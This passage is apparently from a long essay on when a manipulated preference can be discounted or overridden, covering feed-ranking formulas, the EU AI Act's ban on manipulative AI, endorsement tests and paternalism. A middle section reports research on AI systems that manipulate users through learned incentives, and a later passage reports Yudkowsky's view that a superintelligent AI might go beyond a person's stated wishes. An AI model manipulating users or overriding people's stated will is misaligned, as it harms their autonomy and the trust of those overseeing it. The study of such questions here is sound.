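Value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Suppose a system can show a user either a piano lesson or a film of a street quarrel. For the lesson, it predicts a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, with a viewing time of 0.5 in the platform's units, so the lesson's value is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.26. For the quarrel, it predicts chances of 5%, 10% and 5%, with a viewing time of 1, so the value is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 4.00 = 4.85. A 20% chance that the quarrel is clickbait lowers its value by 2 to 2.85, which is still higher than the lesson's. The formula has no term for why the user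 joined the platform, even if she joined to learn the piano.

The penalties for clickbait and poor news might be evidence that the platform cares whether its users have a reason to watch, depending on why the company imposes them. If it only fears that annoyed users will leave, Klenk's verdict still holds.

Some philosophers conclude from such disagreements that manipulation has no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for it, and Shlomo Cohen defended a similar view at book length in 2025. Anne Barnhill thinks that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Her approach is sensible when the question is whether to discount a preference. If we know that the feed would have held the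 user's attention whether or not the videos did her any good, we have reason to distrust her viewing as a sign of what she values, even if we don't call the feed manipulative.

### Systems without ordinary intentions

A platform may test thousands of layouts and notifications and keep those that make people stay longer. We might call some of these manipulative if a person had chosen them, but the word "manipulation" suggests a manipulator with a plan. One could say that manipulation never requires intention, or that machines without intentions never manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many people will probably dislike both answers, and mentions compromises, such as blaming the designer for not taking enough care.

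People also manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them although she does not consciously intend to. Since we do not always require a clear intention before calling a person's behavior manipulative, it would be odd to require one for software.

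*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the question down into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and defines each without assuming that the system has a mind.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's decisions, the user's state and the reward affect one another. If a path leads from a decision to the reward through the user's state, the system has an incentive to change that state. A feed that maximises viewing over a year has such a path, because today's recommendations affect what the user will want to watch next month. A feed that maximises only the next click has less opportunity to change the user, because addiction takes more than one step to develop. An outsider who knows how a company trains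 its system can therefore say a good deal about the system's incentives. That knowledge must cover the training data as well as the stated objective, because a language model can also learn to manipulate by imitating people online.

An incentive does not prove that the system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, a definition meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Another proposed definition requires, among other things, that the system foresees the result, which is hard to check because language models do not store their predictions in a form that people can easily read. A more practical approach is to change the system's environment and see how it responds. If a company switches off autoplay and the feed soon starts keeping people watching in another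 way, the original effect was probably not accidental.

Covertness is the degree to which people do not know how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users whether a system changed them, but users may be mistaken, or may agree just because somebody suggested it. Even the designers do not fully understand some systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not, which raises the problem of the sulking wife again.

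Judging whether an influence is harmful requires comparing its effects with what would have happened otherwise. With enough access, an outside team could randomly assign some people to a different social media feed and measure how their opinions, moods or habits diverge. But the team has to choose the comparison, which might be a chronological feed, a rival's feed or no feed, and then decide whether the difference is bad. If one feed makes people more left-wing than another does, measurement can't settle which group was harmed. Researchers also can't treat every change as harm, since a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is useful only because it changes what pupils believe.

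Outsiders can best measure changes in behaviour and, less reliably, what users know. They can work out incentives if the company describes its training, but they usually need access to the system itself to determine intent. Companies rarely give this access and have a reason to withhold it, since a proven case of manipulation would damage them.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Legislators have to regulate manipulation before philosophers agree on what it is. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways. A system breaks the rule only if it meets several conditions at once.

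The first condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The article does not define "manipulative". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which discusses the draft law, proposes using incentive, intent and covertness to identify purposefully manipulative techniques, but warns that covertness is only a proxy and sometimes misleads. The word "purposefully" could have exempted any company that had not planned what its system did. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give the word a broader meaning, which covers techniques that objectively aim to undermine a person's free choice. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for a purpose in the designer, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects.

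The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Because the effect alone is enough, a company cannot defend itself simply by saying it meant well.

The distortion must also work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This is the hardest part to prove about an individual. Suppose that, in a randomised test, 15 of every 100 people who see a manipulative message take out a loan, compared with 10 of every 100 who do not. A regulator could conclude that the message caused about 5 extra loans per 100 people, without knowing which borrowers it had swayed.

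Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. According to an introductory passage of the Act, harms may accumulate over time. A user who scrolls through a feed for 40 minutes longer than he wants to each night loses little on any one evening, but about 243 hours over a year. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives years of mindless scrolling as an example of cumulative harm. A regulator would still have to show that the feed used a prohibited technique and that the user would otherwise have stopped earlier.

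Much influence remains lawful under the article. It covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to a partner's guilt trip or an ordinary perfume advertisement. Under the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission's guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may suffer some discomfort, but the Commission does not regard that as significant harm. Consumer protection law may still forbid practices that the article allows.

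National authorities enforce the prohibition. Since August 2025 they have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm condition makes the law narrower than most philosophical accounts, since few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The narrower scope is reasonable for a law with fines this large, but it means a company cannot cite compliance with Article 5 as proof that its users' preferences are reliable. Even if the chatbot helps smokers, their wish for another session could still be a product of the subliminal technique.

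### What a finding of manipulation establishes

Critics sometimes infer manipulation from the choice itself. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative. The writer Sarah Skwire objected that they did so because they found the buyers' choices irrational, and she accused them of contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she was fair to them, a critic who infers manipulation from a bad choice cannot then use the manipulation to show that the choice was bad.

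Suppose instead that a critic has good independent evidence that a teacher lied to a girl, telling her the history class was full so that she would take chemistry. The teacher wronged her, even if he meant it for her good. Her enrolment is also unreliable evidence of what suits her, since she would have enrolled whatever her talents. But neither point shows that chemistry is bad for her. Discounting her choice removes it as evidence but gives an observer no reason to think she would be better off in history.

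Two years later she may want to become a chemist. The lie is part of that desire's history too, but so are two years in the laboratory, during which she could have found out that chemistry bored her. To discount her ambition, a critic would need to show that the teacher's lie still distorts her judgement.

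## Whether a person would keep a preference after learning how it arose

Helen earns $45,000 a year and wants a $6,000 handbag from a brand whose advertisements she has been looking at since she was fourteen. A critic who told her that no handbag is worth that much would only be setting his taste against hers. The endorsement test seems to give him better grounds for discounting her preference, because if she would give it up on reflection, he can discount it by her standard instead of his own.

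To apply the test, somebody has to decide how much Helen would know, how long she would think, and how far she could change before the answer stopped being hers.

### Six ways to state the test

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as buy the bag, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a wish for a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him. If Helen is ashamed of caring about handbags and wishes she could stop, she resembles the addict, and a friend has some reason to discount her desire for the bag. If she is glad to be a woman who loves fine things, the desire is her own on this account,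 however much the advertisements influenced her.

John Christman began from the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin and added that the history of a desire matters too (Quante, 2012, *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*). *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes his conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. To apply this test to Helen, we have to imagine her at fourteen, noticing how each photograph makes her a little more envious. Her want fails if she would have thrown the magazine away and passes if she would have shrugged and read on.

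Richard Brandt's version depends on facts about what a person wants as well as how she came to want it. According to Murphy (1999), he counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or if such therapy would produce it. In this therapy, a person repeatedly confronts her desires with relevant information, as vividly as she can, and no one tells her what she ought to want. Helen would picture the bag on its hook after six months, the holiday she could no longer afford, and how she had learned from the photographs to connect the bag with being admired. If her desire for the bag faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

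But a desire can fade for bad reasons. A medical student who pictures an operation in detail twenty times may become squeamish and stop wanting to be a surgeon, though she has learned nothing that counts against surgery. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* similarly objects that the therapy separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but does not show which are rational.

In Peter Railton's version, the fully informed person acts as an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his description of a person, A, who becomes A+ by gaining complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasoning faultlessly about how to achieve his goals. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual position, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, a fully informed Helen doesn't need a book on household budgeting because she already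 knows its contents, but she might well want the real Helen to read it. She might also have lost all interest in handbags and still advise the real Helen to buy a second-hand one for $900, because the real Helen would enjoy it very much.

Raymond Geuss considered whole societies in his 1981 book *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, which reconstructs what the Frankfurt School could mean by people's real interests. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes a passage saying that a critical theory aims at "making agents aware of hidden coercion" so that they can work out where their true interests lie. *Ideal Speech*, in the London Review of Books, quotes another that describes this coercion as at least partly self-imposed. Roughly, people's real interests are those they would form if they had the relevant knowledge and lived in free and favourable conditions. Informing Helen is therefore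 not enough, because her real interests also depend on the conditions she lives in. If her firm's clients trust a bookkeeper more when she looks rich, she may have good reason to buy the bag even when she is well informed, but she may not want it at all in a town without such clients.

The most ambitious version is Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, to give a superintelligent AI the goal of carrying out what humanity would want under better conditions. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong and settled wish held by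 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky expected such a system to choose a few general rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone, so it would probably not make rules about handbags. But he also gives an example of how it would extrapolate one person's wishes. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. Similarly, if Helen wants the bag because she envies her sister, but wishes she were not envious, her volition may not include the bag.

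| Version | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Helen's present desires and knowledge | Nothing, since she only considers which of her desires she wants to act on |
| Christman | Her character while the want was developing | She pays attention to how it develops |
| Brandt | Her desires, until the facts alter them | She pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly |
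| Railton | The character and circumstances of the Helen who receives the advice | The adviser knows everything relevant and reasons faultlessly |
| Geuss | Helen still answers for herself | Her knowledge and the society she lives in |
| Yudkowsky | The real Helen is the starting point | Her knowledge, her reasoning, her character and the people she grows up with |

These tests can give different results for the same preference. If Helen is content with wanting the bag, she passes Frankfurt's test. She may fail Christman's if, at fourteen, she was proud and would have hated being led. She may still pass Brandt's if the thought of the bag delights her even after she has spent a month picturing her bank balance.

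### When manipulation produces the endorsement

Mele's best-known example concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard and came to value hard work by her own efforts over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who study Ann and give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up wanting to work all day. When she reflects on this desire, she approves of it wholeheartedly, because the brainwashers also gave her the values she uses to judge it.

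Frankfurt's test doesn't distinguish the two women, since they have the same desires at every level. Telling Beth the truth may not help either. She might say that the dean did a dreadful thing, but that she now sees how much time she used to waste.

Helen's case could be similar if the advertisements made her both want the bag and admire women of expensive taste. She would then endorse her desire for the bag because she wants to be such a woman, and her endorsement would depend on the advertising as much as the desire does.

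Christman's condition handles this case better, because the old Beth would surely have resisted if she had watched the brainwashers at work. But it may also rule out harmless desires. A boy of fifteen thinks opera is ridiculous, while his mother's records are slowly giving him a taste for it. If he had noticed, he would have stopped listening. At forty he goes to the opera every month and is grateful to her. It would be odd to say that his love of opera is not his own because a clear-headed teenager would have objected to it. Yet if we let the man of forty judge how he came to love opera, it is hard to see why we should not let the new Beth judge how she came to love work.

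Another response is to require that the endorsement itself be free of manipulation. Dworkin, quoted in *Personal Autonomy* (Vice 1999), does this by adding a condition of "procedural independence". A person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and no influence may make that identification alien to her. Vice argues that some people satisfy both conditions and are still clearly not autonomous. Even if she is wrong, the added condition makes the test depend on a prior account of which influences make an identification alien. A critic can't settle whether advertising manipulated Helen by asking what she would endorse, because he must first know whether advertising manipulated her endorsement.

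*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) reports that many people conclude from cases like Beth's that moral responsibility depends on a person's history. But *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to whether she is responsible for what she does. Both sides can agree that Beth's new values are poor evidence of what suits her. If she steals a colleague's research to get ahead, we may blame her for the theft and still doubt that a life of constant work is good for her, because the dean would have given her the same values whether or not it was.

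Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, thinks a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy explains what is wrong both in such cases and in ordinary indoctrination. If what Beth lost depends on how other people treated her, she may not be able to find the fault by examining her own mind, however carefully.

Appealing to second-order desires also leads to a regress. Helen's wish to love fine things is itself a desire, and a critic can ask whether she wants to have it. Her answer would express a third-order desire, and he could ask the same question about that. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that no question about higher levels remains. People do stop asking, and they would never act if they did not. But Beth is as decisively committed as Ann, so decisiveness does not show whether a person is right to stop.

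Higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, are not always more trustworthy than lower-order ones. Suppose a young man in 1955 is attracted to other men but desperately wishes he weren't, because his parents and church have taught him to be ashamed. Frankfurt's test would count that wish as his own and the attraction as foreign to him, even though the wish is the desire that other people worked hard to instill.

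### More than one informed self

Even if we could remove every trace of manipulation from Helen's mind and give her all the facts, her answer might still depend on the order in which she learned them.

Suppose Helen's desire for the bag has a strength of 10 on some scale, and she will buy it only if the strength is above 9 after she finishes reflecting. A tour of the workshop teaches her to see fine stitching, which adds 6. She also learns that the bag costs only $400 to make, which halves whatever desire she has at that point. If she takes the tour first, she ends at (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and doesn't buy the bag. If she learns the cost first, she ends at 10/2 + 6 = 11 and buys it, even though she knows exactly the same things in both cases.

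If Helen were only deciding what to believe, we could call this a mistake, because the same evidence should support the same conclusion in any order. But no comparable rule applies to desires, so we can't say which of the two Helens went wrong.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concluded that such accounts are unworkable. The difficulty is greatest when a person has to compare whole lives. To know what it is like to be rich, Helen might have to live as a rich woman for a while, and she would then carry the memory into any other life she tried. If she had heard of the brand in one life, she could not learn in a later one what it is like never to have heard of it. Wiping her memory between lives would leave her unable to compare them.

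One can reduce the problem in simple cases. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes how a careful experimenter would find out which ice cream a taster likes best. The taster cleanses his palate between flavours, and the experimenter varies the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour.

Rosati (1995), who calls Railton's informed self and others like it "Ideal Advisors", doubts that the same method works for lives. *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin 1995) explains that whether you eat liquorice or peach ice cream makes no difference to your later tastes, but a woman who chooses between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. A normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person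 to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no settled character from which to prefer one of them.

Rosati also asks why Helen should listen to the adviser. To know how a tactless woman hurts her friends, the adviser must be able to feel for them. If the woman herself cannot, she may not care what the adviser wants, just as a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him loves it. The same problem arises with new interests. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a very large, random grid of cells will evolve under fixed rules. With enough schooling, the hunter-gatherer might come to share the scientist's curiosity, but this hardly shows that he wants to know the answer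 now.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. Helen may wish to be more generous than she is, so a generous adviser could speak for something she already cares about. This seems right if she has that ideal, but it does not help if she thinks generosity is for fools and would be softened by long acquaintance with poor families.

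Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown an ideal adviser to be impossible, and points out that her arguments don't refute more modest theories. For example, we could ask what Helen would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions are much closer to what Helen's friends could arrange.

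### Who sets the conditions

A critic who wants Helen to reject the bag can choose a hypothetical in which she does, such as one where she reflects for a month in a monastery or after a week among the brand's unhappiest customers. The manufacturer can choose one where she reflects at a party where everyone has the bag. Both can then claim that they are only reporting what she would want.

Enoch raised a more general version of this worry in 2005. He argued that it makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if Helen's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why we should improve them before consulting them. Enoch suspects that people who do so already have a view about what is good for her and adjust the conditions until her desires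 match it.

Sobel answers that the better purpose of information is to let her desire respond to what the thing is really like. If she wants the bag because she imagines it will last thirty years, but it will fall apart in three, she wants a bag that does not exist. This justifies giving her facts about the bag, but it doesn't obviously justify making her cleverer, kinder or less anxious about her clients. Those changes give whoever runs the hypothetical the most freedom to get the answer he wants.

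Yudkowsky recognizes that the problem would arise for his AI. He admits that the programmers must choose the starting point, including the definition of volition that the system would use to work out a better one. He hopes that the system could then correct their mistakes by working out how people would wish to be extrapolated. But under each of several starting definitions, the extrapolated people might endorse the definition that was used. He allows that there may be several such end points, each best by its own criteria, and would accept any that is a good place to live. This would not reassure someone who thinks it a bad place, and the definition of volition that led there would imply that he would like it if he knew more.

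In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks that people who already value something can make mistakes about how to get it, and that they can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical selves. He doubts that any of these selves sets a standard the person must follow. On his view, Helen cannot just defer to what a better version of herself would say, because she has to take an active part in shaping who she becomes.

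### Three repairs

Defenders of the test can use several hypotheticals instead of one. In later work, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on it and its history under a variety of conditions. Helen could think about the bag by herself, with her sister and with a financial adviser, and she could hear the facts in different orders. If she still wants the bag every time, the result doesn't depend on one critic's choice of setting.

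Agreement among the procedures is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that before any reflection the want is as likely as not to be her own, and that each of three procedures gives the right result 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three indicate that she would keep the want as her own, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if one influence distorts all three results in the same way, they are no better than a single procedure, and the probability is 80%. Beth, for example, would pass in every setting because she takes her new values into all of them.

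Another repair is to remove the influence and let the person reflect. Helen could avoid the brand's advertisements for a year and then see whether she still wants the bag. We would then have her own answer instead of a guess about what a hypothetical Helen would want, and if she chooses the experiment herself, nobody is interfering with her. John Stuart Mill's test for comparing pleasures is appealing for a similar reason, because he trusted the preference of people who knew both.

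But the year will also change her in other ways. She may make friends who despise luxury and teach her to despise it too. If she no longer wants the bag, the advertising may have worn off, or her friends may have influenced her. To find out which, she would need to see whether she still doesn't want it after time away from those friends as well. And no one can remove an influence that acted on her in infancy and helped make her the person who is now reflecting.

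The last repair is to accept partial answers. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories that appeal to informed preferences from those that appeal to ideal ones, and defends the informed kind as more plausible than its critics think. Someone questioning Helen's preference on this basis could claim that she would want the bag less if she knew how quickly it wears out, without claiming to know how an ideal version of her would live.

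Yudkowsky builds some of this modesty into his proposal. He calls the "distance" of an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if her present self would find it incomprehensible. He also measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are and how far they contradict one another. When the result is too chaotic, his AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. It should also need less certainty to heed a warning than to pursue a positive goal for people who can't yet see its point.

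Yudkowsky is stricter about how people should treat each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he says, other people should accept Fred's answer, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling in others' lives for their own good. He did not think the same limit should bind a superintelligent AI, because an AI bound by it might grant a wish that kills the person who made it. An AI that can predict Fred better than his friends can would be more justified in going beyond what he says, but Fred would find it harder to tell whether it was reporting its prediction honestly.

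### What the test can settle

The test works best when the person lacks a plain fact that she would care about. Loeb (1995) gives the example of wanting to see a man hanged, and then learning that he is the defence lawyer, not the accused. Helen's want is just as easy to judge if the bag is a $50 counterfeit and she cares about owning a genuine one. She can correct the want using values that nobody disputes, so we don't need to know what her deepest values are or whether she would form them again. We usually don't need to imagine her answer either, because the shop assistant can tell her that the bag is a fake and ask whether she still wants it.

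Learning how a preference was influenced can also give a person reason to reconsider it. Suppose Helen wants the bag because five friends recommended it, and she learns that the manufacturer paid all of them. If she had relied on their honest opinion, she now has a reason of her own to reconsider. But if she says she has carried a friend's bag for a month and loves it, she has a reason to keep her preference that the payments did not produce.

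The test can also be applied when a person's own attitudes conflict. If Helen thinks debt is shameful but is about to borrow $6,000, an observer can ask whether she would give up her view of debt or her plan to borrow after considering both calmly. He may not be able to predict the answer, but Helen has attitudes on both sides from which to reach one. Even Elster's fox still likes sweet fruit, and he could use that liking to judge his new contempt for the grapes.

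This test is much harder to apply to values that go back to childhood. Suppose Helen's mother taught her, before she could read, that people respect a woman who dresses well. Her mother also taught her what respect is and why it matters. There was no earlier Helen with different values who could have resisted these. If she reflects now, she will use what her mother taught her, and if we imagine her without it, we are imagining a different person. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman himself discusses the worry that requiring people to reflect on their values assumes more self-knowledge than most of them can achieve.

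Helen can still examine such a value piece by piece. She may notice that her clients respect a colleague who dresses badly, or that her own daughter is miserable in expensive shoes, and so come to care less about clothes. But if she considers all this and still thinks a woman should dress well, a critic can't use the test to discount her answer. The test also doesn't show that she would have thought so if a different mother had brought her up.

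## When discounting a preference justifies overriding it

Martin is sixty-eight and wants to give $40,000, most of his savings, to a healing retreat whose organisers have phoned him every evening since his wife died. His daughter Ruth thinks the calls made him want this. Suppose she is right, and the organisers flattered him, lied about their results, and would have made him want to give whether or not the retreat did him any good. Then his wish is poor evidence that the gift is good for him.

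To justify stopping the payment, Ruth would also have to show that the gift would harm him, that stopping it would leave him better off even after counting his anger and humiliation, and that she is entitled to decide. How his wish arose does not establish any of this. If he has a good pension he can afford the gift, and he may enjoy the company at the retreat even if nobody there can heal anything.

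### Six responses, from mild to severe

Ruth and others can do a good deal short of stopping the payment. The table starts with the least intrusive response.

| Response | In Martin's case | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inform him | Ruth shows him the retreat's accounts | The information is true and bears on his choice |
| Ask again later | She asks him to wait a month | His answer may change, and waiting costs him little |
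| Stop the influence | A regulator forbids the calls | The organisers are acting wrongly, whatever Martin decides |
| Widen his options | Ruth finds him a bereavement group | He lacks alternatives that he might want |
| Refuse to rely on his consent | A solicitor declines to draw up the gift | His consent is too unreliable to justify her part in it |
| Act against his stated will | A court takes control of his money | The gift would seriously harm him, no milder step would prevent it, and the court has authority to decide for him |

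The order is only rough. Forbidding the calls restricts the organisers rather than Martin, much as the EU AI Act prohibits certain techniques and leaves users free to choose. But if Martin looks forward to the calls, he loses something too. People can also refuse to rely on someone's consent without forcing her to do anything. A labour inspector could decline to treat Jayamma's acceptance of low pay as proof that it was fair, and she would keep her job at the kiln.

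A rough calculation shows why the milder steps usually come first. Say the gift would lower Martin's well-being by 10 units if it is a mistake and raise it by 10 if it is not, and that blocking it would lower his well-being by 5 either way through lost trust and control. If Ruth is 80% sure that the gift is a mistake, blocking it raises his well-being by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 5 = 1 on average. Asking him to wait lowers it by 1, but suppose it also leads him to drop the gift half the time if it is a mistake, and never if it is a good idea. Waiting then raises his well-being by 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 3 on average. With these numbers, Ruth would have to be more than 93% sure that the gift is a mistake for blocking it to be better than asking him to wait.

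### Mill, Feinberg and choices that are not voluntary

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that a society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. It may argue or plead with him for his own good, but not compel him. Mill thought that each person cares most and knows most about his own life, and that the public will probably interfere wrongly when it interferes in it. The organisers' lies weaken the point about knowledge, since Martin may know himself well and know nothing true about the retreat. But the lies do not make Ruth or a court less likely to interfere wrongly.

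Mill discounted a preference without overriding it. He disliked Mormon polygamy and thought women accepted it because custom had taught them that any marriage was better than none. Yet he opposed suppressing the practice by force as long as the women did not ask outsiders for help and anyone dissatisfied was free to leave. He did not object to sending missionaries to preach against it.

Mill did allow one kind of interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Ruth could say that Martin doesn't want a swindler to have his money either. But she has time to warn him, so by the same reasoning she may at most hold him back until he has heard the truth.

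The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He distinguished soft paternalism, which protects people from harmful choices that are not voluntary enough, from hard paternalism, which also protects them from harmful choices that are fully voluntary. He accepted only the soft kind. On his view, a court may delay Martin's payment to find out whether he understands it, and may block it if he is acting on the organisers' lies. If he learns the truth and still wants to give, the court must let him, however foolish the gift. Feinberg also held that a choice must be more voluntary when the harm is greater or harder to reverse, so a gift of $40,000 needs more scrutiny than one of $40.

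Feinberg's theory depends heavily on the word "voluntary", which a critic could stretch. The critic could call the factory worker's overtime involuntary because the economy shaped the worker's wants, and then claim that forbidding it is soft paternalism. The way to prevent this is to require a defect in how the choice was made that other people can find without first deciding that the choice is bad, such as a lie, a threat, a drug or confusion about what the choice involves.

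### Coercion in the service of a person's own aims

Sarah Conly rejects Feinberg's limit. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people make predictable mistakes about how to reach their own goals, such as underestimating risks and putting off saving, and that telling them about these mistakes often does not help. She thinks a government may therefore compel them if the rule serves their own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to achieve those aims. Her best example is a ban on cigarettes, which would help the many smokers who already wish they could stop.

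Conly's argument does not depend on anyone having manufactured the preference. It applies equally to a smoker who took up cigarettes without ever seeing an advertisement and to one who copied a film star. So even this defence of coercion does not let a critic override a preference because of its origin. The critic would have to show that the preference defeats the person's own aims. Ruth has the beginnings of a case if Martin hopes the retreat will cure his back and it cannot, but Conly's argument does not help her if he wants to give away his money in memory of his wife, who loved the place.

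In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that this is not coercion because their "real" selves have already agreed to it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". An official who admits that he is forcing Martin has to explain why the benefit is worth it, and Martin can argue with him. If the official believes that the real Martin consented, he sees nothing to justify, and he will take Martin's protests as further proof that Martin is confused. Conly avoids this mistake by calling her proposals coercive.

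Public decisions raise a different problem because no single person's wish settles them. Robert Goodin argued in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that officials may leave out some of citizens' preferences before adding them up, and he thought that respect for people could itself justify this. For example, a person may have a spiteful wish that she would rather not have and would never defend in public. A council that ignores it is arguably following her own deeper preferences.

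Discounting preferences can decide the outcome. Suppose 55 of 100 residents want a casino and 45 do not, and 30 of the supporters made up their minds after the casino's advertising campaign. If the council counts those 30 at half weight, support falls to 25 + 15 = 40 and the casino loses. That could be a sensible correction in a survey to find out what would be good for the town, but in a referendum it would take away half of each of those 30 residents' votes. A vote gives a citizen a share of the authority to decide, and she keeps that share even when her opinion is poor evidence of what would be good for the town.

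### A standard that the judge could fail

Ruth's wish to stop the gift has causes too. Martin brought her up to distrust faith healers, and she expects to inherit his savings. If having a cause were enough to discredit a wish, hers would be discredited as well as his. This is the symmetry objection, and it applies to anyone who judges other people's preferences.

It is sometimes legitimate to judge another person's wants, though some people conclude that it never is. A bank clerk whose parents taught her to value honesty can still notice that a caller has lied to Martin. The objection shows only that Ruth needs a more specific complaint than "something caused this", and must be willing to apply it to herself. If her complaint is that the organisers gain from Martin's decision, it applies to her too, because she gains if he keeps the money. If it is that they lied to him, it may not apply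 to her, unless she has exaggerated the retreat's failures to frighten him.

One way to test an objection to manipulation is to imagine the same method serving a different cause. Suppose a children's hospital had telephoned Martin every evening with the same flattery and false figures. If Ruth would have been pleased, her objection is to the retreat, not to manipulation. Barnes similarly criticizes people who doubt contentment only when a disabled person expresses it. Marcuse at least saw the danger when he denied that any tribunal could rightly decide which needs were false.

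### Katz v. Superior Court

In the 1970s, some American parents asked the courts to override their adult children's religious choices, arguing that religious groups had brainwashed them. Many of the children had joined Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose members often gave up their careers and worked long hours raising money. Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith (Barker, *Religious Movements*, 1986).

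California law seemed to offer a route. A court could appoint a conservator, a person with legal control over another adult, for someone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". In March 1977 a San Francisco judge made the parents of five members, all over 21, their temporary conservators. A parent had to be with each member at all times and could choose where they lived, inside or outside the state. The members appealed to the California Court of Appeal in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977).

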